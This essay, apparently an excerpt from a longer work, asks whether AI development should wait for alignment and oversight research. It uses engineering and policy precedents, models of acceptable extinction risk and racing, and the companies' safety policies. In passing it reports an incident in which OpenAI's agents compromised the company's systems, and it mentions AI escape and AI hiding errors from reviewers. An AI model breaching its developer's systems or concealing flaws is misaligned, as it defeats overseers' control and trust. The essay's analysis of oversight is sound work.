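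The Navy originally planned to experiment with two different prototypes of the Littoral Combat Ship. GAO reports that the Navy dropped this plan early and committed to numerous ships before proving what they could do. The first four were to cost $1.5 billion. In March 2005, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* described a schedule that left 12 months between delivery of the first ship and the start of detailed design and construction for the next group, which was little time to learn from the first.

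By August 2010 the Navy was planning to spend more than $25 billion on Littoral Combat Ships by 2035, and GAO (2010) warned that delays and rising costs had put the promised capabilities at risk. The Navy kept buying, and in 2013 GAO found that it had purchased eight of 64 planned mission packages before getting approval for them to enter development. GAO later reported that the Navy's revised schedule had one type of package ready in 2015 and the other two by 2020.

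In February 2022, GAO concluded that the Navy's fleet of littoral combat ships had still not shown that it could perform its missions. By then the Navy had spent more than $31 billion, according to The Day's *After spending $31 billion, Navy's troubled littoral ships can't do the job*. The average price of a ship had risen from $220 million to $478 million, and the planned fleet had shrunk from 55 ships to 35. The Navy moved to cancel the ships' submarine-hunting package the same year.

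The mine-clearing package reached what the Navy calls initial operational capability in 2023 (Defense Daily, *LCS Mine Countermeasures Mission Package Reaches IOC*), 13 years late. In 2025 the Navy retired its four old minesweepers in the Middle East and sent three Littoral Combat Ships to replace them. It ran no operational tests of the package in fiscal year 2025, according to *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

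In March 2026 the testing office said it could not determine whether the ship was effective at clearing mines, because the Navy had not supplied enough data on two of the package's main systems (Military Times, 2026). Mine warfare with Iran was by then a real possibility. On 31 March Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, called the package "very, very good" when fully equipped (Navy Times, 2026). He may be right, but the Navy had given up the older ships before its testers could tell whether the package worked.

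### A waste plant built ahead of its design

The Hanford site in Washington State stores about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste from making plutonium in 177 underground tanks. In 2000 the Department of Energy hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. The plant was expected to cost $4.3 billion and be finished in 2011. To save time, Bechtel designed and built it at the same time, and major construction began in 2002.

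The plant's pretreatment building was meant to separate the waste into two streams, one far more radioactive than the other. Its tanks needed mixers to keep heavy particles from settling, because settled particles could trap explosive hydrogen or let plutonium collect in dangerous amounts. Many of these tanks would be in sealed rooms that nobody could enter once the plant was running, so the mixers had to work for 40 years without repair.

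Outside experts identified the mixing as a major unsolved problem in 2006, but construction continued. By then the project was expected to cost $12.3 billion and finish in 2019. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer who had raised doubts about the mixing, lost his position on the project. His employer denied retaliating against him but later paid $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit. The department halted construction of the pretreatment building in 2012, a decade after work began.

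The department eventually bypassed the pretreatment building for the less radioactive liquid by using a smaller system next to the tanks to remove the most troublesome material. The plant made its first glass from tank waste in October 2025. Treating the more radioactive waste will take many more years, and the department now hopes to bypass the building for that waste too. If engineers had tested full-size mixers before anyone poured concrete around them, they would probably have delayed the start by a few years but saved much of the money spent on a building that may never open.

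### The bomb that plutonium ruled out

Sometimes nobody can test a prerequisite before starting the work that depends on it. In 1943 the Los Alamos laboratory began designing a plutonium bomb called Thin Man, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel. The design would work only if few stray neutrons were present, because too many would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully joined, and the bomb would fizzle.

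The chemist Glenn Seaborg warned in 1943 that plutonium made in a reactor might contain an isotope, plutonium-240, that gives off neutrons by itself. The tiny samples available then came from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and contained very little plutonium-240. Scientists could measure the problem only after a reactor had made some plutonium.

A small reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started in November 1943, and its plutonium reached Los Alamos the following spring. Emilio Segrè's group soon found that the plutonium emitted far too many neutrons for Thin Man, the laboratory's planned gun-type bomb. Plutonium from the much larger reactors under construction at Hanford would emit even more, and separating the isotopes was impractical. The laboratory abandoned Thin Man in July 1944.

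The government spent about $390 million on Hanford by the end of 1945, out of about $1.9 billion for the whole atomic project. Most of the Hanford money would have been useless to the war effort if the gun had been the only possible design. But a small group at Los Alamos had been studying *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium so quickly that stray neutrons matter much less. The laboratory reorganised around implosion in August 1944 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Work on a uranium gun bomb also continued.

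Learning late caused little delay, because Hanford did not deliver its first plutonium until early 1945 and the scientists could redesign the bomb while they waited. Like the study model in the earlier oversight example, the Oak Ridge reactor was a small version of the real system, built early enough for its results to change the plan.

### Vaccines made before the trial results

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, with a budget that grew to about $18 billion. Companies normally wait for proof that a vaccine works before manufacturing it on a large scale. The government paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, knowing it might have to throw the doses away.

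By August the government had committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna, which had started its final trial only in late July. The government supported six vaccines, two based on each of three technologies. Pfizer took no development money, but it had an order worth $1.95 billion that depended on its vaccine being authorised.

Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, and injections began within days. The programme had a target of 300 million doses by January 2021 but had distributed only roughly 50 million by the end of that month. Two of the six vaccines never won American authorisation. The gamble was still worthwhile, because about 95,000 Americans died of COVID-19 that January alone and even a short delay would have done great harm.

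Suppose a vaccine has an even chance of failing and manufacturing it before the trial results are in costs $2 billion. Manufacturing early wastes $1 billion on average, but it also gives an even chance of having doses several months sooner, so it is worthwhile if those months are worth more than $2 billion. The pandemic was costing the country far more than $2 billion every week, so the spending would have been justified even if the vaccine had been quite unlikely to work.

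Warp Speed manufactured vaccines while the trials were still running, but nobody outside a trial received one until regulators had seen the results. A failed vaccine would have cost money and left the public no worse protected than before.

### Do faults cost more to fix late?

Software engineers have long argued that projects should find problems early because fixing them later costs much more. Much of the evidence comes from a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm, who collected data from large projects at companies including IBM and Bell Labs. In Boehm's figures, a mistake in a project's requirements costs 1 unit to fix immediately, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. On the largest projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery.

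*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested whether faults take longer to fix when they are found later, using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, and did not find this effect. It estimated the time per fault by dividing the time teams spent on each review or test by the number of faults removed. A typical requirements fault took 13 minutes to fix in the first review, 10 minutes in early testing of individual parts and 24 minutes in testing of the whole system, but these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was threefold, for planning mistakes.

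They also traced the claim's history and found that nearly everyone who repeated it relied on Boehm's book or related work. One paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's contained data from real projects. Programming tools have also improved greatly since the 1970s, when changing a program was much slower.

However, half of the 171 projects lasted 61 days or less, and the typical team had six people. Boehm had also found a flatter curve for small projects. All the teams used the same management method, which includes frequent reviews, and removed 44% of their faults before coding. The data stop at delivery, but engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported that faults in large projects cost well over 100 times as much to fix afterward. The companies did not publish the data behind those two figures, so nobody can check them.

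There is probably no universal multiplier for the cost of fixing a mistake late. The cost depends on how much other work relies on the mistake. Late changes stayed fairly cheap on a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, and Boehm credited this to a process that dealt with the riskiest parts of the architecture first.

The dispute also concerns faults that programmers know how to fix. A missing prerequisite may have no fix, so even if Menzies and colleagues are entirely right, it does not follow that a developer can safely leave oversight research until last.

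### California's wait for a way to dispose of nuclear waste

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear power stations until the state's Energy Commission finds that a federally approved technology exists for permanently disposing of their most radioactive waste. In 1978 the commission found that none existed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting California's argument that reactors with nowhere to send their waste were a poor economic risk.

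California's condition for allowing new nuclear plants has never been met. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national burial site for nuclear waste, but the federal government stopped work there in 2010 after spending about $15 billion. California's law was still in force at the start of 2026, although legislators had proposed exempting small reactors. The law did not apply to plants already under construction, including Diablo Canyon, which still supplies power.

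Several other states passed similar laws, but most went ahead without them. The federal government promised to start collecting waste from power companies in 1998 and never did. It has since paid them more than $10 billion in damages. The companies keep the waste at their own sites in pools and in steel and concrete containers, which has been safe so far but was never meant to be permanent.

California avoided adding to that waste but gave up a source of low-carbon electricity for half a century. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends largely on how long temporary storage remains acceptable. Few people in 1976 would have guessed that temporary storage would continue after the search for permanent storage had ended.

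### Why were some late discoveries so expensive?

The Warp Speed and Hanford projects both spent billions before they had an answer, so early spending alone does not explain the different results.

| Project | What it had built before the answer | Fallback if the prerequisite failed |
|---|---|---|
| Littoral Combat Ship | Dozens of ships designed around missing equipment | Old minesweepers, until the Navy retired them |
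| Hanford waste plant | A building designed around unproven mixers | None at first, later a bypass for some of the waste |
| Plutonium gun bomb | Reactors that could supply a different bomb | Implosion, and a uranium bomb |
| Operation Warp Speed | Doses and factories for each vaccine | Five other vaccines |

Irreversible spending hurt most when what was built had only one use. Hanford's wartime reactors were still valuable after Thin Man failed, but the pretreatment building had no use without its mixers. AI developers are fairly well placed here because they can use the same chips to train or run a different model.

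AI developers have fewer substitutes to fall back on than the vaccine programme did. The programme could continue after losing two candidates because the others used different technologies. Oversight methods may all fail for the same reason, and nobody has a fallback for overseeing a system that people cannot understand.

Some projects had early warnings that a prerequisite might be missing, but pressure to continue kept them from acting until much later. GAO questioned the Littoral Combat Ship's progress in 2010 and experts questioned Hanford's mixers in 2006, yet spending continued for years. At Los Alamos, scientists dropped the plutonium gun design within months of the bad result. They were under enormous pressure to finish a bomb, but that gave them no reason to keep a design they knew would fizzle.

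Of the four, the Littoral Combat Ship is most like an AI system that depends on alignment research to be safe. The ship could sail without proven mine-clearing equipment, so the Navy could put it into service and hope the equipment would work later. A developer that wanted to copy Warp Speed instead would need a final test as trustworthy as a large vaccine trial, and would have to keep the finished system out of use until it passed.

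## What should happen if the alignment problem is never solved?

If a developer refuses to deploy a capability until alignment research succeeds, and the research can never succeed, the refusal amounts to a permanent ban. California's law on nuclear waste has had this effect for fifty years, although its text only requires the industry to wait. The developer may not know it has imposed a ban, because failed research looks much the same whether the problem is impossible or just hard.

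### Unsolved, unsolvable or solved well enough

While alignment is unsolved but the research is still making progress, the developer should hold back the capability and keep funding the research. If the problem starts to look unsolvable, the developer has a reason to spend less on the research, but the capability is no safer than before. The developer should go ahead with the capability only if there is a separate argument for doing so.

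The ordering example shows roughly when to stop paying for alignment research. After four failed doublings of effort, a fifth has a one in six chance of success and costs about 10.7 units. With a prize of 200, a solution would be worth 0.9 × 200 − 100 = 80, because the developer would still have to build the capability. The fifth doubling therefore has an expected net value of 80 ÷ 6 − 10.7, or about 2.7, so it is barely worth paying for. A sixth would cost 21.3 for a 20% chance of success and would lose money on average. With a prize of 2,000, the developer should pay for even a seventh doubling, although by then the problem is 75% likely to be impossible.

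The developer needs to set a standard in advance for when a problem is solved well enough. California's law on nuclear waste sets a specific one. According to the text on the legal site Casemine, a method of permanent disposal must exist when the state's Energy Commission makes its finding, but the facilities for it don't have to be built yet. The method may also allow for retrieving the waste later.

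Carlsmith argues that approval should cover only the next level of AI capability, because nobody should assume that alignment gets solved once and for all. An oversight method that works on one automated researcher may fail on its successor, so the developer needs new approval for each generation.

### What can a developer do if the gate stays closed?

If the alignment problem is never solved, a rule that alignment must come first can indefinitely block the AI capabilities that depend on it. The environmental group Sierra Club defends California's nuclear law because it can block new plants in this way. *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) recalls that companies had been building plants on the promise that a disposal method would soon arrive. The main argument for applying such a rule to AI is that losing the benefits of a capability is better than losing control of it.

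Long bans are hard to sustain, however. Five American states have lifted bans on new nuclear reactors over the past decade, while 11 still restrict them, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). Carlsmith doubts that countries could maintain an international halt on AI for decades, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. By one estimate, the computing power needed halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in just over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need computing power for experiments.

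A developer could instead build only capabilities that don't need the missing research. Anthony Aguirre has proposed building only "tool AI", which lacks at least one of high capability, generality and autonomy. This could deliver many of AI's benefits, but Carlsmith expects it to sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes. An automated researcher, for instance, is valuable largely because it can carry out long and varied tasks on its own.

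If people cannot judge an AI's work, the developer might also look for a substitute prerequisite, such as containing the system and using only results that a proof-checking program can confirm. But the substitute may cover a different risk. A bill introduced in California in February 2026 would let the state approve newer reactor designs that the federal government has licensed since 2005. Supporters say these reactors are safer and produce less waste, but the waste would still have no permanent destination. Similarly, containment might stop an AI from escaping without stopping people from acting on its mistaken safety advice.

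The developer could also accept a stated level of risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe. This would let it proceed with an imperfect method, and outsiders could see how much risk it had accepted. But nobody can measure the risk reliably, and people disagree widely about how much is acceptable.

Finally, the developer can set a date or budget at which it reviews the plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. A date forces people to re-examine the evidence. But if the gate opens automatically on that date, anyone who wants the capability only has to wait, whatever the research has found. It is safer if the date triggers a decision and the gate stays closed until somebody makes one.

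### Which mistake is worse?

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that it is far worse for a developer to trust an oversight method that doesn't work than to reject one that does. The first mistake could destroy humanity's future, while the second delays the benefits of safe AI.

Let D be the loss from rejecting a working method and L the loss from trusting a failed one. If the method has a probability p of working, the developer should trust it only when

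p > L ÷ (L + D)

If L is 99 times D, the developer should be at least 99% confident. If L is 999 times D, it should be at least 99.9% confident.

Worley suggests relying on fewer assumptions as one way to reduce false confidence, since a method can fail if any one of its assumptions is wrong.

But Worley assumes that someone will eventually build general AI, so rejecting a good method only causes a delay. If the rejected method was the only one that could ever work, the loss is permanent and D is much larger. If D were half of L, the developer would need to be only 67% confident. The two mistakes are therefore closer to equally bad when solutions are very rare.

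When few alignment methods work, a method that passes a test is less likely to work. Suppose a test passes 90% of methods that work and 10% of those that don't. If one method in ten works, a method that passes has a 50% chance of working. If only one in a hundred works, the chance is about 8%. A developer that has seen many methods fail should therefore require the next one to pass a stricter test.

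Delay also leads to lost lives and lost progress. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, Bostrom writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". As in the models of launch timing, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it adds to the risk from other dangers. Carlsmith puts the necessary reduction between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether the aim is to protect humanity's long-term future or people now alive.

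Carlsmith thinks research could achieve this for at least several years, though perhaps not for decades. By the same reasoning, requiring a formal proof of safety could be a mistake. If the remaining risk were 1% and fell by only 0.05 percentage points a year, each year of waiting would add more danger than it removed.

If the research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and the choice is between building the system at its present risk and never building it.

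### How much risk is worth taking?

Economists have tried to calculate what should happen if the alignment problem is never solved. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster economic growth against the chance of human extinction, and notes that such calculations apply once nobody can lower the risk further.

The results depend mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. An extra $1,000 makes a large difference to a poor person and very little to a rich one. Economists call this the *curvature* of utility, where utility is a numerical measure of wellbeing. If the curvature is 1, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

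Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. With a curvature of 2, this puts a year of life today at 6 on the wellbeing scale and the ceiling at 7. A person who could otherwise only stay at 6 would accept a risk r of dying in exchange for unlimited wealth as long as

(1 − r) × 7 > 6

which means a risk below 14%. Jones's full calculation gives 7.1%, because people would get richer even without AI and so have less to gain from the gamble.

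In a simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times yearly consumption, so the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the growth is worth it. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. With a utility curvature of 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they reach it after four and a half years and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is initially as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% growth, so they should never start.

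Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar calculation for an AI that takes over the economy. In their model, everyone dies at once if the AI is misaligned, and otherwise the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be acceptable under each set of assumptions.

| Curvature | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: unlimited wealth at once | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
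|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | – |

Growiec and Prettner consider a curvature of 1.5 realistic and discount future wellbeing by 3% a year. Their table and discussion both give the acceptable risk at that curvature as 0.28%, though one passage of their paper mistakenly gives 0.0028%.

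Their limits at higher curvatures are much stricter than Jones's because of how they measure wellbeing. They treat life at the minimum level of consumption as no better than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On this scale, with a curvature of 1.5, people are already within 0.5% of the highest possible wellbeing, so they have almost nothing to gain. If people consumed only 100 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. Their strict limits are therefore less reliable than the finding that people with a higher curvature should accept less risk.

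Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. Jones finds that if AI halved the death rate, people with a curvature of 2 should accept a 29% risk instead of 4.9%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra possessions.

Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With unlimited wealth and a curvature of 2, the extra weight lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

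Leaders of several AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25%. By these calculations, a risk that high is acceptable only to people who have a curvature close to 1 or who expect AI to lengthen lives greatly. Jones points out in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. A developer that sets its own risk limit may therefore choose one that most people exposed to the risk would reject.

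Growiec and Prettner caution that the curvature of the utility function, which reflects how willing people are to spread their spending over time, may also be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity as a whole should accept.

### Review criteria for an oversight programme

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on the terms of a review before the research begins. The figures below are invented examples for a programme that tests whether debate can be used to oversee an automated researcher.

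| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What result is expected? | Non-experts using the method accept none of 300 flawed research reports and at least 80% of sound ones |
| When is the review? | After two years, or once spending reaches 10 units if that happens sooner |
| What would end the programme early? | The method's error rate doubles with each of two successive generations of models |
| Who decides? | An outside body, with the gate staying closed until it approves |

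The number of reports matters because a weak method can pass by chance. A method that wrongly accepts 1% of flawed reports has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 flawed reports. To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the reviewers would need about 3,000. The flawed reports should also include errors that an AI has deliberately hidden, as Bowkis and colleagues suggested. Requiring a method to accept most sound reports prevents it from passing by rejecting everything.

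If the error rate keeps doubling, the developer should stop funding that method and spend the rest of the budget on another. If the remaining methods all depend on an assumption that the tests have disproved, it should end the programme. Neither result would justify going ahead with the AI capabilities that depend on this research.

The research budget could reasonably be very large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. This could justify spending 5% of national output annually for 20 years, depending on how well the spending works. If the research has stopped reducing the risk, high stakes alone don't justify paying for more of it. Each review should therefore estimate how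 much the last round of spending reduced the risk.

Carlsmith thinks a neutral third party should certify that an AI system meets clear safety standards, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Certification is harder between rival countries, because reviewers may need to see a developer's most valuable secrets and each government would worry about leaks.

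California divides the decision between its Energy Commission and its legislature. The commission makes the finding on waste disposal, but the legislature must receive that finding at least six months before adjourning, so that it has time to act. Meanwhile, the commission can process applications for new plants but cannot grant certificates. Some other states require a vote of the legislature or a public referendum before anyone builds a plant, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

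An AI review could use a similar division. Technical reviewers are best placed to judge whether an oversight method has met its standard. If it has not, and the developer wants to proceed anyway at a stated risk, the decision depends on how people value wealth, longer lives and future generations. Elected representatives have a much stronger claim to make that decision than the developer or its reviewers.

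## Will a developer keep to the order it has chosen?

A review with clear criteria achieves nothing if the developer ignores the result. AI companies have several times promised resources for safety research, or promised to hold back a capability until they had safeguards for it. They have since weakened or abandoned some of those promises.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. As Gan notes, the company pledged it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over the four years. The team published the first weak-to-strong experiments that December. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Tan.

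The team seems to have received far less computing power than OpenAI had promised. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that, according to people familiar with the team, it never got close to the promised 20% and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough for its research. These accounts come from former staff and unnamed sources, but the pledge included no public accounting that could have confirmed or refuted them.

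Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, its value would have shrunk over time, because it covered 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If the company's total had grown fourfold, the pledged amount would have been only 5% of it. The pledge also committed OpenAI to doing alignment research alongside capabilities work, not before it, since it didn't require OpenAI to delay any capability if the team found no solution.

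### What do developers promise now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on what to do if a dangerous capability arrives before its safeguards.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to making safety a condition of further development. In 2023 the company promised to pause the training of stronger models, or delay their release, if it could not meet the safety requirements for them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. But shortly before the release, it had narrowed its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft of the model by some of its employees.

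In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping would not help anyone if less careful competitors carried on. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

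Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model with "high" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. For AI that improves itself, "critical" means roughly that the system can fully automate AI research. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified safeguards that met its standard. This promise could matter a great deal, since the company is trying to build an automated AI researcher. But specifying a safeguard is easier than showing that it works. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

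Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment if safeguards were not ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews, which had applied to public releases, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. That change matters for an automated researcher, which could do damage without being released publicly.

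All three companies have therefore made part of their commitment depend on what their competitors do, which makes the commitment weaker as competition increases.

It is also hard to tell whether safeguards are keeping up with capabilities. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly assessed the incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the company's systems, and concluded that people's success in stopping those agents does not guarantee that they could control more capable ones.

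Safeguards that are good enough for current models may be too weak for stronger ones. A developer could stay within a limit on risk today without having any of the alignment research it will need later.

### Why would a developer deploy at an expected loss?

Drug companies are often reluctant to end failing projects, and AI developers have even more money at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. But Tan's model shows that a developer might deploy too early even if it correctly counted all its own losses.

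Two developers are racing to deploy the same powerful AI. Let V be the value of the AI if it is aligned, π the chance that it is aligned, D the harm that a catastrophe would do to each developer, and I the cost of deployment. The developer that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. As long as S is below one half, going first is better when

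V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

But deploying has a positive expected value only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

When V is between these two values, a developer would rather go first than second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose the AI is worth 2,000, has a 40% chance of being aligned and costs 100 to deploy. If it is misaligned, each developer loses 2,000. If it is aligned, the second developer gets nothing. Going first is better than going second whenever the AI is worth more than 250, but it has a positive expected value only above 3,250. At 2,000, the first developer expects to lose 500 and the second expects to lose 1,200. If the loss from misalignment were twice as large, the expected losses would be 1,700 and 2,400, and going first would still be better by 700.

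A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AI would have only a 30% chance of being aligned, the advantage of going first rises from 700 to 900. In this case, the worse a catastrophe would be, the more eager the developer is to deploy. Tan points out that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing at the frontier partly by the dangers of leaving it to others.

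The comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. If both wait, neither loses anything, whereas deploying carries an expected loss of 500. If there is a chance c that the rival deploys while the developer waits, the expected loss from waiting is 1,200c, so waiting is better when c is below about 42%. With the worse catastrophe, that limit rises to 71%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters when a rival might hold back, and Tan's result applies fully only to developers who have ruled that out.

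### What would make waiting worthwhile again?

To change the payoffs, Tan considers having a regulator require a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys without independent safety certification. In the example, a deposit of more than 700 would remove the advantage of going first if the developer were certain to lose it. In Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only when the AI is misaligned, which raises the figure to about 1,167. The deposit would have to be 4,000, twice the harm to each company, to make the developer wait until deployment is worthwhile for both companies together. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit twice the size of a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still discourage some early deployments.

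Ordinary liability law works in the same direction. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave it intact, and Mowshowitz agrees, but both think liability alone is not enough.

The developers could also agree to share the prize. If the second developer in the example received 44% of the AI's value, it would do about as well as the first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that, in its model, removing competition for the lead closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated development. An agreement that leaves each company free to choose how much computing power goes into research does not slow the race at all.

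Independent monitoring would help as long as it showed that rivals were far from deployment. Tan warns that monitoring could also set off a final rush, when a company learns that its rival is nearly ready. Sharing the prize would reduce the temptation to rush too.

### Can rivals hold back together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

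*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government help. Each firm can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the firms are level, they can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Pacing is close to the ordering rule for a prerequisite, because capability never gets ahead of safety research.

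Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If λ measures the danger of racing, then

- when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing
- when λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last
- when λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but racing cannot.

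In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that briefly slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 on their scale, but it would earn 0.3448 if it raced from the start.

The table applies the formula to a danger of 0.9, with α = 2 and β = 1.

| Speed of safety research (g) | Danger needed for pacing to last | Danger above which racing cannot last | Outcome at a danger of 0.9 |
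|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Firms are more likely to cooperate when safety research is fast, because they give up little growth by waiting for it. If the research makes almost no progress, the same firms race. This is a problem when the required research may be impossible, because voluntary restraint is least likely to last when the research is failing.

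Greater danger encourages restraint here, unlike in Tan's model, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see what their rivals do and respond, while Tan's developers assume the rival will go ahead. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they often use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them. If a firm can race without its rival noticing, it builds a lead that the rival cannot remove later. In the middle range, pacing may therefore last only if the delay before a rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten it by monitoring models before release.

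Transparency can also make firms less willing to cooperate. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make cooperation harder, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again once detection is fast enough.

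### What did people propose in 2026?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day or so (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the full text).

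In September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree to limit the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In November, he also proposed a legal waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for regulation: a pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, a rule that only older models may help with AI research, and a monthly cap on risk.

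| Proposal | Does it enforce an order or a speed? | What someone must measure | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Neither, it asks for tools | Nothing yet | It does not settle when to use the tools |
| Amodei's waiting period | Speed | When a new model starts helping with AI research | The wait ends whether or not safety research has succeeded |
| Pause | Speed | Whether all computing power serves customers | Rivals abroad could catch up |
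| Minimum shares | Speed, plus effort on safety | How each company uses its computing power | Safety work can also advance capabilities |
| Older models only | Speed | Which models help with AI research, and their age | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Monthly risk cap | Closest to an order | The risk of catastrophe | The estimates depend on judgement |

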